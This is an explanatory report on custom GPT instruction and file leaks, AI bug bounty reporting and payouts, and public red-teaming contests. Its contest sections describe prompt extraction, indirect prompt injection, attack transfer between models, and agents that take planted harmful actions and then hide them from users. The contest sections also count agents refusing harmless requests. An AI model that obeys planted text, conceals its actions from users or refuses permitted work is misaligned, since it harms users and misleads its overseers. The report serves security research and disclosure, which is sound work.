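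Leaked instructions are hard to verify, because the model may have invented them and only the builder has the original. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests and accepted only consistent results. They also built their own copies of the GPTs with the extracted instructions, attacked these copies, and found that the output matched the instructions they had put in. This shows that the method can recover real text, but not that it did so for each original GPT. The downloaded files are better evidence, because they include an entire O'Reilly textbook, which a model could hardly have invented.

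All of the models in these studies are now old. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the original versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so even the most recent of these percentages is weak evidence of how readily today's models reveal their instructions. Most of the leaks found by Shen and colleagues come from ordinary code, and a new model would not fix those. For example, OpenAI would have to change its server to stop it from sending a file's full text to the browser, and only a new test could show whether OpenAI has done so.

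### Does it help to tell a custom GPT to keep a secret?

Many builders add a sentence to a custom GPT's instructions telling it never to reveal them. Yu and colleagues found several such sentences among the instructions they extracted. To test a popular piece of protective wording, four of the researchers, all experienced in attacking language models, had ten tries each against four protected custom GPTs. All four researchers got the instructions when Code Interpreter was on, but only one did when it was off, on the ninth try. All four got the files in both cases. According to the paper's summary, the experts always succeeded, but its table shows that they failed in three of the 16 tests.

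Shen and colleagues took three pieces of protective wording from custom GPTs that had blocked their downloads. They tested each one by itself and with three sets of ordinary instructions, making twelve test GPTs, each containing four invented documents. Five leaked nothing, one leaked a single document and six leaked everything. One piece of wording leaked nothing by itself but everything with each of the three sets of instructions. The wording that most explicitly forbade downloads did best. Builders therefore cannot assume that wording that works in someone else's custom GPT will work in theirs.

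The results of Wu and colleagues look much better. They added protective wording to their copies of existing custom GPTs, apparently 27 in all. Their most successful attack had extracted the instructions of 96.3% of the GPTs, but none of their attacks worked after the wording was added. Leaks of details about custom tools and files fell from 100% to 7.4% when they asked directly, and to 22.2% when they put the request in outside material.

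But the protective wording included examples of common attacks taken from the same collection the researchers used for testing, so the results may overstate how well it stops other attacks. The researchers did not have anyone try to invent an attack against the new wording, as the experts in 2023 had done. They describe their defenses as a proof of concept, and they did not measure whether the extra wording makes a custom GPT less useful to honest users.

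Protective wording is worth adding because it takes little effort and will probably stop a customer who asks out of curiosity. It is unlikely to stop a competitor who spends an afternoon rewriting the request. Users can also switch models, so a builder who has tested the wording on only one model doesn't know how it will work for users on others.

### What only OpenAI can fix

Builders and OpenAI can each do something about most of the leaks, but a builder can often only reduce the damage:

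| Where the leak occurs | What a builder can do | What only OpenAI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata and the start of a conversation | Give files uninformative names | Stop sending details the user does not need |
| File search | Leave sensitive text out | Send only what the answer requires |
| Code Interpreter | Switch it off | Make the access check work |
| The model's answers | Add explicit protective wording | Train models to withhold hidden text more reliably |

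Switching off Code Interpreter is the most effective change a builder can make. In the June 2025 study, it stopped every download of an original file. But the custom GPT loses data analysis, and OpenAI warns that custom GPTs accept some file types only when the tool is on. Even then, the full text of a file could still leak through file search. Shen and colleagues suggest adding meaningless files for the search tool to pick up first, but this depends on behavior that OpenAI has not documented and could change at any time.

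With Code Interpreter, a careful builder's security also depended on other builders, who could be careless or malicious. According to *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, the tool put files from all of a user's custom GPTs in one shared space, so someone who built a malicious GPT could steal or overwrite files from the user's conversations with other custom GPTs. Su and colleagues observed the same lack of separation in 2024. Builders could protect their knowledge files from this by keeping the tool off, but only OpenAI could separate the spaces. Likewise, only OpenAI can fix a flaw in the servers that call actions.

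Shen and colleagues built test bots on two similar platforms, Poe and FlowGPT, and gave them the same four documents. Poe showed users the files' titles and contents in a window for sources. On FlowGPT, the researchers found no leaks in the metadata, the data flows or the bot's answers. This suggests that at least the first three leaks came from OpenAI's design and that such products can avoid them, though a few test bots cannot prove that FlowGPT is secure.

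OpenAI therefore bears most of the responsibility for the leaks through its servers and for the failed access check, whether or not its bounty rules count them as bugs. Its 2023 warning said that conversations might include file contents, but few builders would have taken this to mean that an entire file could reach a user's computer without appearing in the chat. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the store monitor for leaks and copies and alert builders to them, and Ogundoyin and colleagues wanted it to run automatic security tests on every new custom GPT.

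Builders are responsible for what they upload. OpenAI explains in its guide how instructions and files work but does not promise to keep either secret.

### What to put in a custom GPT

The safest assumption is that anyone who can use a custom GPT can read everything its builder put into it. Much of the material in a typical custom GPT is harmless if users read it. The bicycle shop loses nothing if a customer sees its retail prices or learns that the chatbot was told to be friendly. But it should delete the supplier column, even if the instructions tell the chatbot to keep it secret. It should also leave the ten percent discount out of the instructions if it would mind customers knowing about it.

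Some custom GPTs need confidential data to be useful. Zhang et al. and Ogundoyin et al. both advise keeping such data in an outside service behind an action. The service can then use ordinary code to decide what each user may see. For example, the shop's order system could release a delivery address only to a customer who has logged in. If it released the address to anyone who typed an order number, the address could still leak.

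The action's description should not contain passwords or other secrets, because Wu and colleagues obtained details of all 40 custom tools they asked about. Many builders may also struggle to set up an outside service. Among the popular custom GPTs that Zhang and colleagues studied, 34% had knowledge files but only 2.6% used outside services. Builders who cannot set up a service that checks who is asking should leave confidential data out of their GPTs.

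The retirement of custom GPTs does not remove the problem, because a builder who migrates one to a plugin carries over its instructions and files. Builders should delete anything confidential before they migrate. According to OpenAI, the original custom GPT becomes read-only after migration but stays usable until its retirement date. Its builder can then no longer remove confidential data, such as a supplier column, that users can still ask about.

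## What happens to a report, and what does it earn?

Jacob Krut, a bug bounty hunter and engineer at Open Security, was building a custom GPT when he found a serious flaw in OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed it, and Krut published the details in November 2025.

The flaw was in actions, which make OpenAI's servers send requests to an address that the builder supplies. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, the servers did not check these addresses properly, so a builder could direct requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot normally reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. Krut used it to obtain an access token, a temporary key that identified ChatGPT's servers to other parts of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The token could have let an attacker into the cloud systems that OpenAI uses, though the article does not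 say how far.

Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd. Krut said OpenAI rated it as high severity and quickly patched it. SecurityWeek could not tell whether OpenAI had paid for the report.

A flaw like this suits a bounty well. OpenAI's engineers already knew the type, which has been on a standard list of the most serious web application risks since 2021, and they could repeat Krut's test to check the patch. The flaw had little to do with the language model. Krut also used his own custom GPT, so he did not need to touch anyone else's.

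Two researchers reported a weakness in custom GPT configurations through Bugcrowd in November 2023, but their report was marked "not applicable" because it concerned model safety.

### Triage and severity

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, according to its policy on public identifiers (OpenAI, 2025). Its security team then checks whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do, and may ask the tester for more information. OpenAI promises further updates only when it has something noteworthy to share, so a tester may wait for weeks without knowing whether anyone is working on the problem.

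Severity depends mostly on what an attacker could gain and how hard the attack would be. A flaw is more severe if it exposes every customer's files rather than a single file name, or if exploiting it takes only an ordinary account rather than an employee's password. Bugcrowd's scale runs from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational). Testers and companies often argue about the rating because it largely determines the reward.

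Language models make triage harder because they can produce convincing evidence of a breach that never happened. In May 2025 someone gave one of OpenAI's models a recording of speech and got back what looked like another customer's financial data. They reported it the same day and received an automated acknowledgment. Twelve days later no person had replied, and they wrote again. In July they published a warning. After that, it emerged that the model had received an empty input instead of the recording and had invented the text. Many of the sums were suspiciously round, and they matched no public records.

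A similar-looking report had the opposite result. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it produced detailed information that had not come from his account or files. According to *URGENT*, a paper about the case, the report received a P1 rating and a $2,000 reward. This is the reporter's version of events. The reward suggests that the company took the report seriously, but it does not prove that the paper explains the cause correctly.

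Neither person could have settled the matter without OpenAI's records. A prompt reply from OpenAI in the first case might have prevented a false public alarm.

### Repair

Even an ordinary flaw can survive the first attempt to fix it. In 2023 OpenAI fixed a flaw that had let attackers take over ChatGPT accounts. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher named Fathi then found a bypass that exposed users' full chats. Fathi says he worked with OpenAI until it had dealt with all the variations. This was possible because every variation abused the way the servers stored copies of private pages. Neither Fathi nor the researcher who found the original flaw received a reward.

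It isn't always obvious from an attack whether the repair will be this straightforward. In March 2026 the security company Check Point reported that a single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT secretly send a user's messages and files to an outsider. A malicious custom GPT could have done the same to anyone who used it. The data escaped through a gap in the system where ChatGPT runs code, not through a flaw in the model itself. OpenAI had fixed the problem on February 20, and The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. After the fix, the model might still follow a malicious prompt, but it could no longer send data out by that route.

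In November 2025, another security company, Tenable, published seven flaws and attack techniques that exposed ChatGPT to indirect prompt injection. An attacker could have used them to steal information from a user's chat history. OpenAI had addressed only some of them by the time Tenable published.

A company usually has to train a model further to make the model itself more resistant. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal model that invents prompt injections, tries them on other models and revises them until they work. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 and said that this made it much more robust, while its earlier models remained highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. Someone who reports a prompt injection may therefore see no improvement until the next model is released. Even if the reported attack then fails, the new model may only have learned to recognize that wording.

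A company can add a filter sooner than it can retrain a model, but an attacker may find wording that the filter misses. The company can also limit the damage from a successful attack. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering personal accounts an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's connections to the web and outside services. An attacker's text can still mislead the model, but the model has fewer ways to send out private data. This protection is easier to trust than training because ordinary code enforces it, but users lose some useful features, so most will probably leave it off.

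### Credit, public identifiers and release

Once OpenAI has fixed a flaw or reduced the danger enough, it works out a publication date with the tester, who must keep the details confidential until then. If OpenAI publishes an advisory or release notes, it will credit the tester on request, by name, alias or employer. Many bounty hunters value the credit because a record of serious findings helps them get invitations and paid work.

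Some flaws also receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each flaw its own identifier so that people discussing or repairing it know they mean the same one. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. It usually reserves a number early in the repair, shares it with the tester, and publishes the entry later.

But OpenAI generally assigns numbers only to flaws in software that it distributes, such as desktop apps. It does not usually assign them to flaws on its servers, and it never assigns them to misconfigurations, jailbreaks or hallucinations. Krut's flaw was on the servers, so it would not normally get a number.

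The distinction makes practical sense because a CVE number helps customers find out whether they need to install an update, and only OpenAI can update its servers. But judging OpenAI's security by counting its CVE entries would miss flaws like Krut's, which can be among the most serious. The public often learns of such a flaw only if the researcher writes about it.

Researchers often publish a few weeks after the repair. Check Point waited 38 days. Another company, Zenity Labs, found that a single malicious link could create an AI agent that had an employee's access and needed no approvals. OpenAI fixed that flaw by June 8, 2026, and news outlets reported the details on July 24. A delay of this length does users little harm, because a repair to OpenAI's servers protects everyone at once.

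Choosing a date for a model failure is harder. The attack may never stop working permanently, so OpenAI has to decide when it has reduced the danger enough. If it sets a high standard, the tester could wait indefinitely.

### Flaws with more than one owner

In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They needed two flaws, each in a different organization's software. One was in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, which the company Discourse develops and hosts. The other was in OpenAI's own login system, which let people sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts.

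Through the employees' accounts, the researchers could reach OpenAI's internal code. They proved this by proposing a harmless change to it, and then stopped testing. As Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini recount in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they had gone from the first discovery to the internal code in less than 72 hours. They reported the flaws to both companies on the same day:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Discourse |
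|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Received the report and confirmed a fix about 14 hours later | Received the report |
| July 26 | – | Replied |
| July 27 | – | Had a fix ready |
| July 28 | – | Published a security advisory |
| September 1 | Paid $6,500 and marked the report as resolved | – |

Both companies acted quickly, even though July 26 was a Sunday. The researchers published their account on September 13, after the flaws they had used were fixed.

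OpenAI added a comment to the published timeline saying that its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the reward was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. The researchers had therefore taken a risk by testing the forum. The reward does not necessarily mean that OpenAI approved of that part of the attack, and other testers cannot assume that it would treat them the same way.

The forum flaw affected many organizations besides Discourse. It came from a free library that programs use to open certain kinds of image, and Jaiswal and colleagues traced that library to Slack, Meta, GitHub's product for businesses and several popular tools for building websites. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they had not labeled the change as a security fix, and Discourse's copy did not include it. Public identifiers help to prevent this sort of oversight,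 because a company that depends on hundreds of free libraries cannot read every change to them but can check a catalog of known flaws.

When OpenAI finds a flaw in another organization's software, it checks whether it uses that software itself and normally works with the organization responsible. In some circumstances, it may alert public bodies that handle such flaws, or the public, without the organization's consent. But OpenAI keeps the reports it receives confidential except from what it calls "relevant partners," and does not promise to tell a competitor with the same weakness. A tester whose jailbreak also works on Claude or Gemini should therefore expect to contact those companies separately, if the program's terms allow it.

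### A common report for AI flaws

Several groups have tried to make reporting easier. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as public databases and government bodies. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one to use for a particular flaw. Some had found a flaw that affected several developers and wanted to know where to send it. They would often have to fill in several different forms.

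OpenAI's reporting form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, an American nonprofit that works on security for the government, has 53. A short form encourages people to report, but the company may have to ask for missing details. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the exact version of a model and how the person reached it, since the same model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The model's name would help little with the bicycle shop's custom GPT, because the fault might be in the shop's instructions or its order system.

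Longpre and colleagues also found that only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and that eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. Only one gave guidance on sexual images of children. Possessing or sharing these can be a crime, so a tester who attached one as evidence, as they would a screenshot of any other flaw, could be breaking the law.

The researchers built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, to deal with these problems. It asks a few questions about the type of flaw, then shows only the fields that apply. Six of the 17 to 30 fields are mandatory. The tester can download the finished report and send it privately, or have the tool send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Every recipient gets the same information in a standard format that its software can read.

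If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, this could let the tester fill out one form instead of four. For the bicycle shop, which is unlikely to be on any list of recipients, the tester could download the report and email it to the owner.

But a report that reaches more people is also more likely to leak before anyone has a defense, which matters most if it contains a working jailbreak or a dangerous answer. The choice of recipients therefore needs as much care as the format. A shared format also doesn't settle who should pay, and it can't make any company pay or fix the flaw. Bounties normally reward only the first person to report a flaw to a given company, and if four companies receive the same report on the same day, each may think the flaw is mainly another's responsibility. Companies could agree on rules for this, as they have begun to do for grading cyber jailbreaks.

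### What OpenAI advertises and what it pays

OpenAI has raised its maximum reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $172,000 in less than four years. The payments that have become public are much smaller:

| Period | Advertised rewards | Known payments |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2023 | $200 to $20,000 | None to the two researchers behind the 2023 account flaw |
| From spring 2025 | Up to $100,000 | Average under $800 over three months of 2025; $5,000 the highest on the public list; $6,500 to Hacktron in September 2026 |
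| From November 2026 | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses | Too early for figures |

In the three months before Krut's flaw became news, OpenAI's average payment was less than $800, under 1% of the $100,000 maximum it was already advertising, according to figures from SecurityWeek. OpenAI may have made larger payments that were not public, and the maximum is meant for rare and very serious flaws. Still, the average is a better guide for someone deciding whether to spend a month looking for flaws in OpenAI's products. At that average, a hunter would need at least seven successful reports to earn $5,000.

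The number of rewarded reports gives a rough estimate of the program's size. OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to Abdullahi, and the total was 409 a year later. That is about 200 in a year, or 17 a month, roughly twice the earlier pace. If the average payment stayed below $800 that year, OpenAI paid all its bounty hunters together less than $160,000, which is less than it now offers for a single exceptional flaw. One unlisted payment of $100,000 would greatly change this estimate, but the estimate suggests that the program was cheap for OpenAI and that few people could have made a living from it.

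Short promotions have offered more for certain flaws. For about five weeks in spring 2025, OpenAI paid between $400 and $13,000 for flaws in access control, such as one that lets a customer open another customer's records by changing a reference number.

Hacktron's $6,500 bounty was above the highest public reward of 2025, but it looks low for an attack that reached OpenAI's internal code. It was also below the $7,500 maximum that Quinn reported for the safety bounty. OpenAI had a reason to leave the forum out of its calculation, since it had told testers not to attack the forum. But the danger came from the combination, and a criminal would have had no reason to respect the boundary between the two companies. Someone could surely have sold access to OpenAI's code for more. Hacktron also gained publicity, and two months later OpenAI announced that the firm would test OpenAI's connections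 to outside services. That work may well have been worth more to Hacktron than the bounty.

According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's largest base reward stayed at $100,000 after the November 2026 increase, and bonuses account for the other $72,000 of the $172,000 maximum. Bonuses depend partly on the quality of the report and partly on a loyalty program with five tiers. More importantly, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws to more than four times their previous level on average.

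OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports that were still waiting for a reward, and promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Hacktron's payment was about a month too old to qualify. A few months of payments must become public before anyone can tell whether the increase has changed what hunters earn.

A reward can be high even when a flaw is hard to repair. OpenAI's invited biology program offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which the company may never fully prevent, because the possible harm is so great. For most other work on model failures, OpenAI funds research instead of paying for individual reports. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that it had funded 28 projects in two years, on subjects including prompt injection, from more than a thousand applications. A grant pays for months of work that may not produce a single reportable flaw,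 but fewer than 3% of applications succeeded.

### AI-written reports and AI-assisted hunters

In 2026 it became much harder to judge how much work went into a report. A person who knows little about security can ask a language model to look for flaws in a product and write up the results as an expert would. Some of these reports describe real flaws, while others describe code that does not exist or behavior that harms nobody. The company has to investigate to find out which reports are real.

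GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store and share code, changed its bug bounty that summer. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reported on July 24 that GitHub now had a public program and a private one. A private program makes it easier to respond promptly to known testers, while the public one still lets everyone else submit reports.

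Large numbers of weak reports can delay the valid ones. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a month, 20 of them valid, and each report takes an hour to check. That is five hours of checking for each valid report. If AI tools bring in another 400 reports, 20 of them valid, the company learns of twice as many flaws but spends 500 hours checking reports instead of 100, or 12.5 hours for each valid one. If it doesn't add staff, a report like Krut's could wait weeks for someone to read it.

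Companies can respond by asking for better evidence. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's November increase includes a larger reward for high-quality reports, and OpenAI says that reliably demonstrating a flaw helps its engineers find the cause. Asking for a demonstration also discourages people from submitting whatever a model produces, because a flaw that does not exist is hard to demonstrate. A private program protects the staff's time more directly, but it favors people with an established reputation. A newcomer with a good finding may have to send it to the same public queue as the worthless reports.

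Rejecting reports simply because AI helped produce them would make little sense. Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to work on the OpenAI flaws, and the result was accurate and serious. They also knew which part of the forum software was worth examining, and they stopped once they had proved they had access. Criminals can use the same tools and have no reason to stop, so companies have less time to fix a flaw before someone else finds it. Honest hunters who use similar models may also find the same flaws more often, and usually only the first to report a flaw gets paid.

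OpenAI's engineers now use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, as bounty hunters do, and to test fixes. In March 2026 the company released Codex Security, an agent that searches code for flaws. During its trial, the agent examined more than 1.2 million changes to other organizations' code and reported 10,561 high-severity issues, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI's bounty had rewarded about 400 reports in three years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the bounty counts only flaws that the company has accepted, but they show how quickly automated searches can create work for the people who maintain software.

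Those people are often volunteers and may have no security team to sort the reports. In October 2026 OpenAI set out a five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI finds (Zorz, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026). OpenAI drew the plan from PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The plan lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The following month OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that lets AI agents temporarily shield a flaw while the maintainers prepare and test a permanent repair.

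## What do public contests against chatbots find?

Unlike a bounty, a public contest can record unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones. In two of the largest contests so far, entrants got every model to fail, although some models failed many times more often than others.

### How organizers design a contest

Organizers of a contest to attack the bicycle shop's custom GPT would first have to choose a target. Attacking the live chatbot might expose real customers' orders, so they would probably build a copy with invented data, which would lack anything they didn't think to include. The target can also be a defense. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest asked researchers to get indirect prompt injections past specific defenses. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), a post by the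 Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC).

The organizers then have to say exactly what the chatbot must not do. "Print a number from the supplier column" is a good rule because nobody can argue about whether the chatbot broke it. "Treat a customer unfairly" covers a more interesting failure, but entrants would dispute many of the rulings. Organizers therefore tend to choose outcomes that are easy to check, and their contests find fewer problems of other kinds.

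Someone or something must also judge the entries. A program can instantly check whether the chatbot printed a supplier's price, but deciding whether it insulted a customer takes more judgment. *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* describes a contest by the GSMA, a trade association for mobile networks, in which three randomly assigned judges review each entry and two must approve it. This works for a few dozen people in a room. With thousands of entries, organizers usually have another language model judge them, and some entrants will find out what it wrongly accepts.

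Entrants do what earns money, so if a contest paid for every success, someone with one good attack could send in a hundred small variations. If it paid only the first person to succeed, speed would matter most. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels and used time only to break ties. At a small event in 2025, Gray Swan, a security company that runs some of the largest contests, offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed the judges, according to its *DEF CON 33*.

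Time limits matter for a similar reason. The GSMA's sessions last 25 minutes, which is long enough to try familiar tricks but not to study a model closely.

Contest organizers decide who gets the data. If they publish every successful attack, researchers can check the results, but anyone else can use the attacks. If they give the data only to the sponsoring companies, outsiders have to trust the summary of the results.

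### Password games and DEF CON

Many people first attacked a chatbot in a game. In Gandalf, which the security company Lakera released in 2023, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, and its defenses get stronger at each level. Such games teach people how models fail, but they are poor evidence about real products because the designers want players to win. The games remain popular, and in August CrowdStrike (2026) announced a $100,000 game in which players manipulate AI agents that a fictional villain has turned into weapons.

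DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, held a much larger event in August 2023. The 2,244 participants attacked models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days. Each participant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or under two and a half minutes per task, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

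ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* reports that participants found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. The difficulty of getting them to break rules may be due more to the 50-minute limit than to the chatbots themselves. The finding about falsehoods is more convincing, because more time would only have produced more of them.

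In 2024 the organizers changed the task. Entrants had to show that a system did not meet the claims in its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The system combined OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, with a filter called WildGuard. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes one such claim, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer would not disprove this claim, so an entrant had to show that the model failed to refuse more than 5% of such questions.

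Suppose an entrant asks 20 such questions and the model answers three of them. A model that refuses 95% would answer three or more in about 8% of such tests, so the claim could still be true. If the model answers four, the figure falls to under 2% and the claim looks doubtful. The entrant must also report the refusals along with the failures. The organizers could check this, because their software recorded every prompt and answer.

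*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day contest in which 495 people submitted 200 reports and the organizers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. At first, most reports fell short because they showed one jailbreak instead of a systematic problem. To keep people interested, the judges introduced rewards of $50 for single examples and $500 for systematic ones. Entrants then mass-produced single jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and this change, but later produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350.

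The CSET writer won the prize for the best single report by showing that OLMo would give legal advice, including summaries of laws that did not exist. The first version of the report had eight prompts, and the judges asked for 20. The developers then changed the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice, but the model still gave the same advice. The warning was a useful correction, and a search for forbidden answers would probably have missed the problem.

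The rule also has a weakness, because a developer who claims very little is hard to prove wrong. The organizers avoided this by deliberately making claims that OLMo could not meet. A company that had to pay for every broken claim might claim much less in its model card.

While checking reports, the judges discovered that they had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer directly. Many of the reported failures therefore resulted from how the two were connected.

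### 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 language models in a contest run by Gray Swan. Britain's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues describe the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

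The organizers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. In each one, an agent had simulated tools, rules and something it must not do. For example, a medical clerk must not show one patient another patient's records, and a calendar assistant must not delete all of a user's appointments. In some scenarios, entrants talked to the agent directly. In others, they could only plant text in data the agent would read, as the buyer did with the delivery note in the bicycle shop's order system.

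Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000, or 3.5%, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario. Gray Swan (2025) published the success rate of attempts against each model, which ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The rate for GPT-4o was 2.41%. Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so the public cannot use the contest to compare all the companies that took part.

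Planted text worked much better than direct conversation. Zou and colleagues give success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Both rates are above the 3.5% for all 1.8 million attempts, so they were evidently calculated from a smaller set. For forbidden actions the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. A business that worries mainly about rude or devious customers may be overlooking the more effective kind of attack.

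The contest had prizes for the most successes, for being first to break a particular model in a particular scenario, and for beginners. It also rewarded people who found agents refusing harmless requests, which matters because an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless. The top five entrants each had exactly 924 different successes, so they were ranked by speed. The tie suggests that 924 was the maximum. The fourth-place entrant won the most money, $9,262, because the other prizes counted too.

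Programs judged some entries and language models judged others, with three models voting on each. Entrants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the AI Security Institute. The judges still accepted some entries that should have failed. One task was to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and the judges passed an answer that was a single word repeated a hundred times. Another required an agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but the judges accepted an entry in which the agent believed the price was fair. Zou and colleagues found these errors by reading a subset of the entries and do not say how common they were. The count of 62,000 is therefore probably a little too high, although entries that the judges wrongly rejected would have the opposite effect.

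### Attacks that carry over between models

After the contest, Zou and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and attacks aimed at almost any other model worked on the weakest models.

The researchers also selected 4,700 of the best attacks as a fixed test, or benchmark, and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. The 19 included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so a company cannot assume that a new model is safe just because nobody has attacked it yet.

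Some attacks needed little adapting. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Using such a template takes no skill. Because the same template can work on different models, a business that keeps a second model in reserve may find that both are vulnerable to the same attack.

The near-100% result applies to an attacker who already has the best attacks from 2,000 people. An ordinary attacker would do worse, at least until someone published the collection, which is why Zou and colleagues planned to keep it private.

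Bigger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but failed at about the same rate.

### Attacks that the user does not notice

The second contest covered only indirect prompt injection and added the condition that the agent had to do something harmful and then give the user an answer that did not reveal it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes.

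| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share that succeeded | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per success | About $3 | About $5 |

The similar shares do not show that agents had stopped improving, because the tasks, models and rules were all different.

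Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario began with an ordinary user request, such as summarizing urgent emails. The entrant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email. In the email example, the entrant's goal was to make the agent mark an important message as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss a deadline.

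A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final answer, mainly on whether the answer revealed the attack. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models false names that differed from person to person. They could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgment. The published success rates are successes divided by all attempts, including unsubmitted ones.

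Dziemian and colleagues give exact rates for five models in their text:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

The other eight models were between Gemini and Opus, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models near the bottom of the range. Entrants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario but Opus in only 13 of 37, despite about 12,000 attempts. The count leaves out four scenarios from a trial round. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that use tools (4.8%), followed by those that operate a computer (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

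These rates leave out attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but its answer didn't hide it. Counting those, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and Opus and GPT-5 did so in between 1% and 3%. When Opus took the action, its answer hid the attack only about a quarter of the time. A warned user can change a password or call the bank, but can't take back files the agent has already sent to a stranger.

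The contest was easier for attackers than real life in other ways too. They could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. The organizers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them detect an attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

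An attacker could succeed with Opus more often than the average of once in 200 tries, because that average includes beginners and failed experiments. A criminal would use an attack that had already worked. When the researchers repeated attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked on the same model again at least half the time.

The successful attacks also carried over unevenly. The researchers ran 2,679 of them against all 13 models and two others:

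| Attacks that had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
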